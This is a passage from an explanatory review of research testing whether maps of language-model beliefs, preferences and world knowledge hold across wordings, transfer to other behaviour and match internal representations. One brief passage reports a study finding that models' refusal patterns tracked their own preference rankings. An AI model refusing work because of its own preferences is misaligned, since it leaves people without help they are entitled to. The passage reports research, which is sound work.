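Rankings allow a stricter test of whether a single scale fits. Chawla and colleagues used a rule called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. If all three lie on one scale with independent noise, A is at least as far above C as it is above B, so the model should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts 84%. If the model picks A over C only 40% of the time, the deficit is 30 percentage points, measured from the 70% minimum.

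The researchers averaged the deficit across sets of three items, counting it as zero where the rule held. They compared this average with the deficits that arise by chance in answers simulated from a single noisy scale. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, clearly broke the rule when it had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to hit the old woman rather than the athlete.

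The excess over chance varied widely. In comparisons of city populations with wording and order held fixed, it was typically 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B and 6.3 for OLMo 3 7B. A single scale therefore summarizes Qwen's answers very well and OLMo's poorly, although a significance test rejects it for both.

A mix of consistent rankings can produce answers that no single ranking could. Suppose a model answers from the ranking A, B, C 40% of the time, from B, C, A 30% of the time and from C, A, B 30% of the time. It picks A over B under the first and third rankings, so 70% of the time. It picks B over C under the first and second, also 70% of the time. But it picks A over C only under the first, which gives the 40% from the example above.

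Chawla and colleagues' mixture model works in this way, but it allows noise within each ranking:

P(A chosen over B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(aₖ − bₖ))]

Here πₖ is the share of answers that come from ranking k, and aₖ and bₖ are the scores of A and B in that ranking. The term αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks A or B with equal probability. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and calculated how many each model effectively used. Two rankings with equal shares count as 2, while shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

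| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

\* The fitting procedure did not settle properly, so these values are unreliable.

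One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas. The model spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Describing people's answers to the same dilemmas took about 2.6 rankings. The largest group of human answers (59%) broadly resembled Gemma 4's ranking, while another 26% spared doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. But describing Gemma 4 31B's answers on jokes took about three rankings, so having one consistent ranking is not a general trait of the model.

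A count of 1.0 also does not mean that one ranking fits perfectly. Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas still broke the rule by about 3 points more than chance would explain, and adding rankings did not help to account for this. In trials on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so values near 4.9 indicate little more than that there are several rankings. Chawla and colleagues also note that several rankings can look the same as noise that affects many comparisons at once.

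The factual tasks matter most for mapping a model's knowledge. About one ranking was enough to describe the answers of three of the seven models on city populations, and one was enough for three models on half-lives. Where a model's answers required more, Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items, such as DeepSeek's conflicting positions for Denver. But a single ranking doesn't guarantee knowledge. They suspect that some models produced one uninformative order of half-lives because they had too little information to produce conflicting ones.

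### What an unstable map means

Röttger and colleagues compare the compass test to a spinning arrow. If a model's position changes with the prompt, the test may be unreliable, or it may be accurately tracking something that changes, as a weather vane does.

Which map is right depends on which of these explanations is true. If a model has a stable leaning and the wording adds random noise, researchers should average over many wordings. If the leaning depends on the situation, an average describes no particular situation, so they should draw a separate map for each. If the answers come mostly from a habit such as agreeing, the axes are mislabeled, and a better average won't fix that.

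The evidence suggests that the pattern belongs partly to the model and partly to the test. The left-libertarian lean of larger chat models has mostly persisted across changes of wording, language and questionnaire, so the format of one test can't fully explain it. The exact coordinates have shifted, and differences of two or three points between models mean little unless the researchers used the same range of prompts for both. The one-way switches between multiple choice and free text, and the sudden support for astrology, suggest that the models tend to agree with the statements they are given.

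Instability is also uneven. Röttger and colleagues found that contradictions were concentrated in some of the statements, while on others the models gave the same answer however they were asked. They place the models somewhere between a single stable character and a collection of possible ones. Similarly, a model can be unsure where Denver belongs and still rank most other cities sensibly. An unstable answer therefore counts against the part of the map that depends on it, and marking the uncertain parts would be more accurate than giving the whole map a single score.

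To settle whether a pattern belongs to the model, researchers would need to fit a map to answers in some formats, use it to predict answers to new questions in other formats, and compare its predictions with those of rival explanations. For the political compass, the rivals could include a map with one position per policy area, a mixture of several positions, and an explanation that assumes only that the model agrees too often. If the compass's two axes predicted the unseen answers best, that would be good evidence that they describe the model. If the tendency to agree predicted the answers equally well, the compass would mainly describe the test. Most compass studies have instead measured how far the scores move. Chawla and colleagues did compare rival maps on unseen pairs, but they used the same wordings for fitting and testing.

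The same test would be easy to run on geography. The smallest Qwen model's map was all land, which could mean that the model had not learned where the sea was or that it favored the word "Land". A researcher could instead ask for a "yes" or "no" on whether each point is at sea. A preference for the word "Land" gives no reason to expect either answer, and a habit of saying "yes" would turn the whole map into ocean. A model that had learned the coastlines should produce roughly the same continents under both questions.

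## Whether the map predicts behaviour it was not drawn from

A map can stay the same however the questions are worded and still describe only how a model answers one kind of question. Predicting held-out answers doesn't rule this out, because those answers are to the same kind of question. A harder test, called *transfer*, is whether the map predicts a different kind of behaviour, such as whether a model's ranking of cities by population predicts how many hospitals it would give each city.

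### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested transfer using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained three models from scratch to give directions, using only routes built on this map. Each route was written as an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

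By the usual measures, all three models had learned the city's layout. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe identified the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. When given a pair of places that was not in its training data, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map the routes implied. They collected the random-walk model's routes for 6,400 pairs of places and fitted streets to them with a program that used real streets wherever it could. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors couldn't account for this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the same program produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

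"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a simplified game of Connect Four to explain how a model can have a bad map of Manhattan and still give a legal next turn almost every time. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Similarly, many intersections in Manhattan allow the same turns, so a model can confuse two of them and still give a legal direction.

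Longer continuations reveal more of these confusions. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The *compression* score is the share of such pairs for which the model allows the same continuations. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones that still left the destination reachable.

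| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of moves replaced | Valid routes, 75% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Replacing 1% of moves reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, whereas a driver who knew the streets would have found another valid route.

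GPT-4 showed a similar gap on logic puzzles about who sits where. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible (a compression score of 0.21). Newer models may do better.

The random-walk model handled most detours even though its implied map looked absurd. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found a largely accurate map of Manhattan. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify at least 90% of the model's visits from the activations. They attribute most of the illegal moves to the model losing track of its position. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their goal, but the places used to draw the implied map were typically 32 moves apart. Late in a long ride, with the goal still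 far away, the internal signal for the current position became so weak that signals for other intersections could interfere with it.

Their results also change what the compression score means. They inspected 146 pairs of routes from that test, and in every pair the activations showed the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. Yet 94 of the pairs had failed the test, so in those pairs the model represented its location correctly where the routes met and made its errors afterwards.

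In the other two models, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position from the model's internal state at fewer than a fifth of the intersections. This is by the same measure, which counts each intersection separately instead of averaging over rides. The detour test had therefore correctly indicated a problem with these two models. All three models did fail on detours, but those failures could not show whether a model lacked a good street map or had one and lost track of its position on it.

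### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts well can apply what it has learned to a new task. Their example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler accurately described the orbits of the planets in the seventeenth century, but Isaac Newton's later laws also explained why planets move as they do and applied to many other problems.

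The researchers trained a model on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, which means that it accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then asked it for the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After further training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

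To find out what rule the model was following, the researchers trained it on forces from another 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three of the formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), didn't include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

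Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit model behaves as if it used rules of thumb that work only for particular tasks. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such rules might preserve which moves are legal but not where every piece is. They took a model that could predict legal moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Such a board is enough to predict the next legal move, but not to work out which player has more pieces.

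Part of the orbit model's difficulty may come from the task. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a record of its positions contains little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula. This can't explain why distance was missing from some of the formulas, since the positions do show it. The further training also changes the model, so the test measures both what the model had already learned and how readily it learns a new task. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up, begins by noting that the reason for the failure was still unclear.

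The same caution applies to maps of what a language model knows. A model that gets every coastline right might still fail to answer correctly when asked whether a ship could sail between two points without crossing land. A correct answer would be evidence that the model can use its geographical knowledge for more than labelling points, but the original map can't provide that evidence.

### One number for sixteen answers

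The street and orbit models were small, and each did only one task. Smolin and Wilder tested transfer in general-purpose language models and got much better results. They asked whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief about a case, could connect its answers to many different questions about that case.

The cases came from three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and other details, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
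- **Werewolf.** In this party game, most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a game so far from one player's point of view and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model reads about two versions of a survey experiment and judges which one produced the higher average result.

Each domain had 500 cases, and each of nine models gave 16 separate outputs per case. Three were judgements of likelihood: a numerical probability and two answers on five-point scales. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was only about whether to act, for instance whether to screen the patient. For the remaining 12, the question also stated when acting would be worthwhile, using four thresholds, each expressed in three ways.

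For a threshold of 20%, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. In the third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In all three, acting when the probability is above 20% gives the best average result.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model's outputs on a case all depend on one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. The following formula links it to a decision:

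logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold in the prompt, and logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit converts a probability into a number that can be positive or negative. The slope β determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes around the threshold, and the offset α raises or lowers the model's overall probability of acting.

Suppose the degree of belief is 0.8, the threshold is 2/3, the slope is 2 and there is no offset. These values are only an illustration, since the thresholds in the study ran from 5% to 33.3%. The logit of 0.8 is 1.386 and the logit of 2/3 is 0.693, a difference of 0.693. Multiplying the difference by 2 gives 1.386, which corresponds to an 80% chance of acting. With a slope of 10, the model would follow the threshold almost strictly, and the chance would be 99.9%. A model that tends to avoid betting might instead have a slope of 2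 and an offset of −1.386, which would make the chance 50%, as though the threshold were 0.8.

Smolin and Wilder require the slope to be positive, which keeps z from encoding arbitrary behaviour the way the string of digits for henry's grid could. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can form 8,192 patterns, and an unrestricted rule could reproduce all of them from z. If the slopes are very steep, each decision changes from no to yes at a single value of z, so the 13 decisions can produce at most 14 patterns. Real answers are noisier, but a model that regularly screened the patients it considered healthy and ignored the ones it considered ill would still fit badly. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible rising curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

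They fitted the curves to some of the cases and tested them on about 100 others in each domain. For each test case, they estimated z from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. In these basic tests, each decision had its own slope and offset.

The main measure of success was *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases with different outputs that the predictions put in the right order. If a model screened one patient but not another, for example, the prediction should have given the first patient a higher chance of screening. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. For highly capable models, concordance ranged from 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions depended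 only weakly and noisily on the estimated belief, whereas those of the strongest models came close to following a fixed threshold.

These tests involve predicting one kind of answer from another, but the curves had been fitted to earlier examples of both. In a harder version, the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three ways of describing a threshold and predicted decisions under the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then combined both tests. This required giving all the decisions the same slope and offset, so that they differed only in their thresholds.

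For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation when both the domain and the description were new. A formula fitted to bets about kidney disease and survey experiments could thus predict votes against suspected werewolves. The predictions lost much more accuracy for less capable models. These models' thresholds for acting also changed with the description, and they often acted only on a stronger belief when the decision was described as a bet.

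For the best models, a researcher may not need the full set of outputs, because just asking them for a probability preserved more than 90% of the predictive performance. This works less well for weaker models, whose stated probabilities are poorer summaries of the estimated belief.

A rival explanation is that z describes the patient rather than the model. Almost any sensible system would lean towards screening an elderly patient with diabetes, so its answers would rise and fall together without a shared belief behind them. Another experiment in the study is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and answered questions after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models gave for a case. Answers also generally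 predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. Since the patient was the same throughout, the estimated belief must partly reflect what happened in that particular run. A further check would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's probabilities. If this worked as well as using the model's own probabilities, z would mostly describe the cases.

The results may also depend on the prompts, which told the models to give their reasoning before each answer. A capable model could write down a probability every time and compare it with the threshold. That would make its behaviour predictable, but the belief would exist partly in the text, and there might be no stable quantity behind it. The decisions were also all answers to multiple-choice questions, so they may not predict what a model would do in a clinic's records system.

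The belief also may not be knowledge. A model that was confidently wrong about which patients had kidney disease could still make bets and screening decisions that follow from its mistakes, and the formula would predict those decisions just as well.

### Preferences that did not make models try harder

If a degree of belief can predict decisions, a scale of preferences might predict which outcomes a model will work for. Mazeika and colleagues called the scores on their preference scales *utilities*, economists' term for how much someone values an outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model writes better when good writing would bring about an outcome it prefers.

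They started by repeating the measurement with seven recent models and four groups of outcomes. Three groups involved saving various numbers of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. On average, the fitted scales predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and group. As one would expect, saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility. On DeepSeek V3.2's scale, saving 60 humans scored 3.23 and saving one jellyfish scored −2.17.

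The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry was the best. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. The prompts were otherwise identical. Three other models judged which entry in each pair was better, in both orders and without seeing the outcomes.

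Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so this is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt made a clear difference:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
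| Urging the model to make an effort against no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Entries written with urging easily beat ordinary ones, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. Entries written for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones, so the models were not already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to more wins. On the essays, letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

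Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives. Their data rule out a large average effect but not a small one, especially as the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. The results for harmful outcomes show that the outcome tied to an entry can affect its quality. But the researchers chose those outcomes because they expected developers to have trained models against them, rather than taking them from a model's ranking. The result therefore shows a general response to harmful requests and does not show that the utility scales predict behaviour.

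A utility scale can predict some behaviour beyond the choices used to fit it. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues, in *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), found that models' advice about donations and their pattern of refusals both matched their preferences. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent, so the scale apparently does not predict how hard a model will work.

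### Games, word associations and questionnaires

Transfer can also fail when the new behaviour is another choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers about what they would prefer, then used them to predict choices in games. It looked only at the final round, where a mismatch can't be due to strategy because there is no future move to plan for. It compared predicted and actual results for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The most consistent mismatch was in the model's own payoff. Results for the partner and the environment varied with the game and the model.

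Word associations also have a mixed record of predicting behaviour. In the experiment that Ku and colleagues described, models' associations between gender and work were related to their later decisions. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with jobs that men mostly do, yet did not systematically favour men when choosing candidates for those jobs. An accurate map of a model's associations may therefore wrongly predict whom the model would hire.

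Personality questionnaires given to language models often fail before anyone compares the answers with behaviour. If a questionnaire measures several traits, answers to items about the same trait should vary together, which psychologists check with factor analysis. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites work by Peereboom and colleagues in which models' answers grouped mostly by whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the score, rather than by trait. Sühr and colleagues found that models would agree both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

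A score built from such answers gives no clear prediction of how sociable a model would seem in conversation. These findings concern the questionnaires, so they suggest poor transfer but don't demonstrate it. Studies of stated opinions provide more direct evidence. Zhou and Ackerman cite Xu and colleagues, who found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it.

Lin also gives an example closer to knowledge. In a false-belief test, a model has to work out what someone will think when they have missed an important fact. On one difficult version, GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time when the story put an object *in* a box, but never when the object was *on* the box. Someone who had mapped GPT-4's understanding of other minds using only the first wording would have badly overestimated it. The result comes from a model several generations old, but it shows that a small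 change in wording can make a map's predictions fail.

### Why the belief carried over and the preference did not

Any explanation of why one map transferred so much better than the other is conjecture. Smolin and Wilder did not study preferences as incentives, Zhou and Ackerman did not study beliefs, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model in both studies.

The most plausible explanation is that the belief was relevant to the new behaviour and the preference wasn't. All 16 outputs about a patient depended on whether the patient had kidney disease, and many of the prompts said exactly how the probability should affect the decision. A model that follows instructions well would use the same estimate each time. But the best translation of a Chinese passage is the same whether a sponsor will save pandas or jellyfish, so such a model should translate it equally carefully in both cases, whichever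 animals it would choose to save if asked.

The findings of Slama and colleagues fit this explanation. Preferences are relevant to advice about donations and may be relevant to refusals, but they have little bearing on how to solve a problem correctly. The explanation also fits the harmful outcomes, if developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects. Developers have no similar reason to train a model to write better essays for causes it ranks highly.

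The failure would then count against the assumption that the model pursues what it ranks highly, but not against the utility scale as a description of how the model evaluates outcomes. People usually pursue what they rank highly, so the assumption is easy to overlook when a score is called a utility.

Other explanations are possible. Beliefs may be more stable than preferences in these models, because training gives the models facts to match but far less consistent guidance about values. The models in the belief study also reasoned before answering, so they could have recalculated the same probability. The utility scale failed on the essays even with reasoning, but reasoning may have been necessary for the belief map to succeed. Finally, a change in a yes-or-no decision is easier to detect than a slight improvement in an essay.

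An experiment could separate these explanations by measuring both quantities in the same models. Suppose a model reads about a set of charity projects. Researchers estimate how likely it thinks each project is to succeed, and how much it values each project's aim. The model then divides a budget between the projects, and separately translates a passage in a competition whose prize goes to one of them. The explanations make different predictions:

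| Explanation | Dividing the budget | Quality of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| A map transfers where its quantity is relevant | Beliefs and preferences both predict it | Neither predicts it |
| Preferences are less stable than beliefs | Beliefs predict it much better | Neither predicts it well |
| Preferences act as weak incentives | Beliefs and preferences both predict it | Preferences predict it slightly, given enough comparisons |

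Repeating the experiment with no reasoning allowed would show whether the belief map depends on the model working out a probability in writing. If the map's predictions became much less accurate, it would be a good guide to models that write out their reasoning, but not to any quantity that exists in them before they start reasoning.

A similar test of geographical knowledge could use a model's land-or-water map to predict whether the model would send a lorry or a ship to each point. Successful predictions would mean little where the map is correct, because an atlas would give the same ones. The map's mistakes would be especially useful, because if it joins Madagascar to Africa, for example, it predicts that the model will send a lorry across the Mozambique Channel. If the model sends a ship instead, the map shows how the model labels coordinates but not what it knows about the sea.

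## Whether changing the mapped quantity inside the model changes its behaviour

A model that says a lorry can drive across the Mozambique Channel may have an internal map on which Madagascar touches Africa, or it may have learned each of its mistakes separately. Researchers with access to the activations can test this directly by looking for the quantity that the output map supposedly describes, changing it, and checking whether the answers change as the map predicts.

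### A board inside the network

The best-known early test used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Li and colleagues used a probe to read the contents of each square from the activations of a network that predicted legal Othello moves. They then altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and the network's predictions changed to fit the new board.

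Suppose a row contains one of your discs, then one of your opponent's, then an empty square. You can play on the empty square because that traps the disc in the middle. If an edit turns the middle disc into one of yours, there is nothing left to trap in that row, and the move should become illegal unless it traps discs along some other line. So if the network uses an internal board, we can predict exactly which moves should change, whereas we would have no reason to expect those changes if it had memorised sequences of moves.

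The 2022 probe was a small neural network. A simpler *linear* probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, did much worse at telling black discs from white ones. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe worked well if they labelled the discs "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent, instead of black and white.

A little algebra shows why this helps. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m × p = 1 and white when m × p = −1. If the activations contain m and p, a linear probe can compute only

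am + bp + c,

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their two results add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their results also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative. No weights can do both. The larger probe could succeed because it could in effect multiply m by p.

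The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the network's task, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two formats, so both formats describe the same boards and predict the same moves. Anderson used this kind of translation to argue that behaviour can't identify a format. Here the probes do give evidence for one format, because it can be read off with simple addition.

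A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white discs might have concluded that the Othello network had no representation of the board. Similarly, someone who fails to find the counterpart of an output map inside a model may have looked for the wrong axes. Finding the counterpart doesn't mean that it explains all of the model's behaviour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites later studies in which the Othello network also relied on brittle rules of thumb.

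### Coordinates that a probe can read

The geographic version of this research began in 2023, when Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the names of landmarks such as the London Eye. They trained linear probes to predict each landmark's latitude and longitude from the model's activations, and the predictions formed a recognisable map of the world.

An online post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B and the same 40,000 landmarks, leaving out about 7,000 for which the model had not correctly named the country. It also trained probes to find each landmark's position on a globe, using three coordinates:

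x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude)

On landmarks the probes had not seen, the average error was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. The error would probably have been larger if the missing landmarks had been included, since the model had the least information about them.

Probes can't answer the post's question of whether models use a globe. Both the flat map and the globe could be read from the model's activations, but they put some places at different distances from each other. Fiji and Samoa are about 350 degrees of longitude apart on a flat map centred on Greenwich, but only about 10 degrees apart on a globe. To learn which one the model uses, if either, a researcher would have to change the coordinates in the activations and see how this affects the model's answers about distance.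 The post doesn't include this experiment.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain how information can be readable without being used. Suppose an activation has two parts, and the later layers use only one of them. If the coordinates are in the other part, a probe can recover them perfectly, but changing them won't affect the output. This could easily happen in practice because activations contain thousands of numbers, and some weighted sum of them may well match a simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

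They turn this into a condition. Let z be the activations, g(z) the quantity that a probe reads from them, and f(z) the network's output. Let h pick out one aspect of that output, such as a stated distance. The network has a *causal* model of the quantity if there is a function φ for which

h(f(z)) = φ(g(z)),

at least approximately. In other words, the quantity is enough to predict that aspect of the output, and this should remain true after someone edits z. Their example is a network from 2017 that learned to continue Amazon reviews one character at a time. Its developers found a single artificial neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed it at 0, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive text.

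Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also ask whether a quantity is *learned*, meaning that an equally simple probe could not have read it from the network's input. They doubt that researchers have shown this for geography, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map. Commenters on the globe post made much the same point. This weakens the case that the network worked out the map for itself, but it has no bearing on whether the network uses the map, since a model could still answer questions using a rough map taken from word counts.

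### Good winds and bad winds

Even when changing a quantity changes the output as expected, that is not enough to show what the quantity represents. The most thorough demonstration of this concerns *valence*, how good or bad a situation is for whoever is in it. Earlier in 2026, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov proposed that training with rewards uses an internal direction in language models that tracks how well things are going. In September, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar direction in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*.

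Their main model, Qwen3 4B, moved through text mazes on an 11 by 11 grid. In each run, an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile worth either 15 points or −15. Every run had a twin with the same maze and wind, but only one of the two included a message, three steps before the wind, with the wind's destination. The researchers averaged the activations after good winds, subtracted the average after bad winds, and used the difference as their candidate direction. An activation's position along this direction is its reading.

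The researchers tested whether the reading measures the valence of what happened. If it does, two runs that end in the same known outcome should give the same reading, however the model learned of it.

To test **convergent validity**, the researchers had the maze program report the change in score after the wind either as a number or as a sentence. They measured how often a random good outcome got a higher reading than a random bad one, which would be 50% by guessing. A direction fitted to numbers scored 67.0% on numbers and 64.8% on sentences, so it kept 87% of its advantage over chance. The other models kept at least as much. Directions fitted to sentences worked less reliably on numbers, and Gemma 3 4B kept only 37% of the advantage.

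The discriminant validity test checked whether an earlier announcement affected the reading. The program's stated score was the same in runs with and without an announcement. A direction fitted to runs with an announcement scored 83.0% on such runs but 58.0% on runs without one, keeping 24% of its advantage over chance.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced single sentences in finished transcripts. Swapping the announcements of a good and a bad wind slightly reversed the average gap between good and bad readings. Swapping the reports of where the model had landed shrank the gap by only 18%. The comparison somewhat favours the announcements, because the landing reports in these transcripts gave only coordinates, and the model would have had to work out the score from them. Even so, the readings depended heavily on what the model had been told earlier.

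The test of **nomological validity** checked two predictions. The first was that the gap between good and bad readings would grow as the wind approached. It grew in three of the four models but shrank in Gemma. The second was that the reading would help predict how many points were still to come. In Qwen3 4B, it added only 3.7% to the explained variation, below the 10% that the researchers counted as substantial.

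To test causal validity, the researchers first pushed the activations along the direction by the amount that a bad announcement would normally move them. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while pushes of the same size in eight unrelated directions each changed at most 1%. A push six times as large changed about half of all moves, compared with 3% to 4% for unrelated directions.

They then removed the direction from runs with an announcement. If the model normally used it to respond to good and bad news, removing it should have made the model's moves in the two cases more alike. The measured difference fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. So although the direction could steer the model, the model's usual response to announcements did not seem to depend on it.

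Li, Chen and colleagues repeated the tests after training the model to collect rewards in mazes:

| Test | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage kept from numbers to sentences | 87% | 97% |
| Advantage kept from announced to unannounced runs | 24% | 40% |
| Contribution to predicting future points | 3.7% | 30.1% |
| Reduction in the response to announcements after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |

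Before maze training, the direction passed the convergent test, failed the discriminant test and had mixed results on the nomological test. It passed the steering half of the causal test but failed the removal half. Training made the direction much more relevant to future points and to the model's moves, but its reading still depended on what information the model had been given in advance. The researchers conclude that the direction is related to value but does not simply measure how good the outcome was. They trained only one model for this comparison, so another training run might give different figures.

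Successful steering does not show what a direction represents, for two reasons. A direction made by subtracting bad cases from good ones contains everything that tends to differ between them, including the wording of earlier messages, and steering along it changes all of these at once. Steering can also activate a route through the network that normally does nothing, so the resulting behaviour doesn't show how the model works without steering.

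The failed removal doesn't prove that the model never uses the information. The edits affected only the latest position in the text, at one or three layers, so the model may have recovered the announcement from earlier words.

The method used for the valence reading also applies to knowledge, although that reading is not itself a piece of knowledge. A direction that raises a model's estimate of a city's population should pass the same tests. It should work for both numbers and words, not depend on whether someone mentioned the city earlier, and predict related facts. Removing it should make the model worse at comparing cities.

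### Knowing about the wall and walking into it

A month later, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's information about its surroundings relates to what it does. They gave GPT-OSS 20B a 9 by 9 grid with walls, drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose to go left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 of these decisions.

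Before the model began to reason, probes correctly identified in every test case whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They identified its exact position 34.8% of the time, against 2.6% for guessing, and came within one step of it 95.5% of the time. All these figures were lower after the model finished reasoning.

The researchers also estimated how much the model valued each position, by looking for values that would make its actual moves likely. They then defined the *belief–action gap* as

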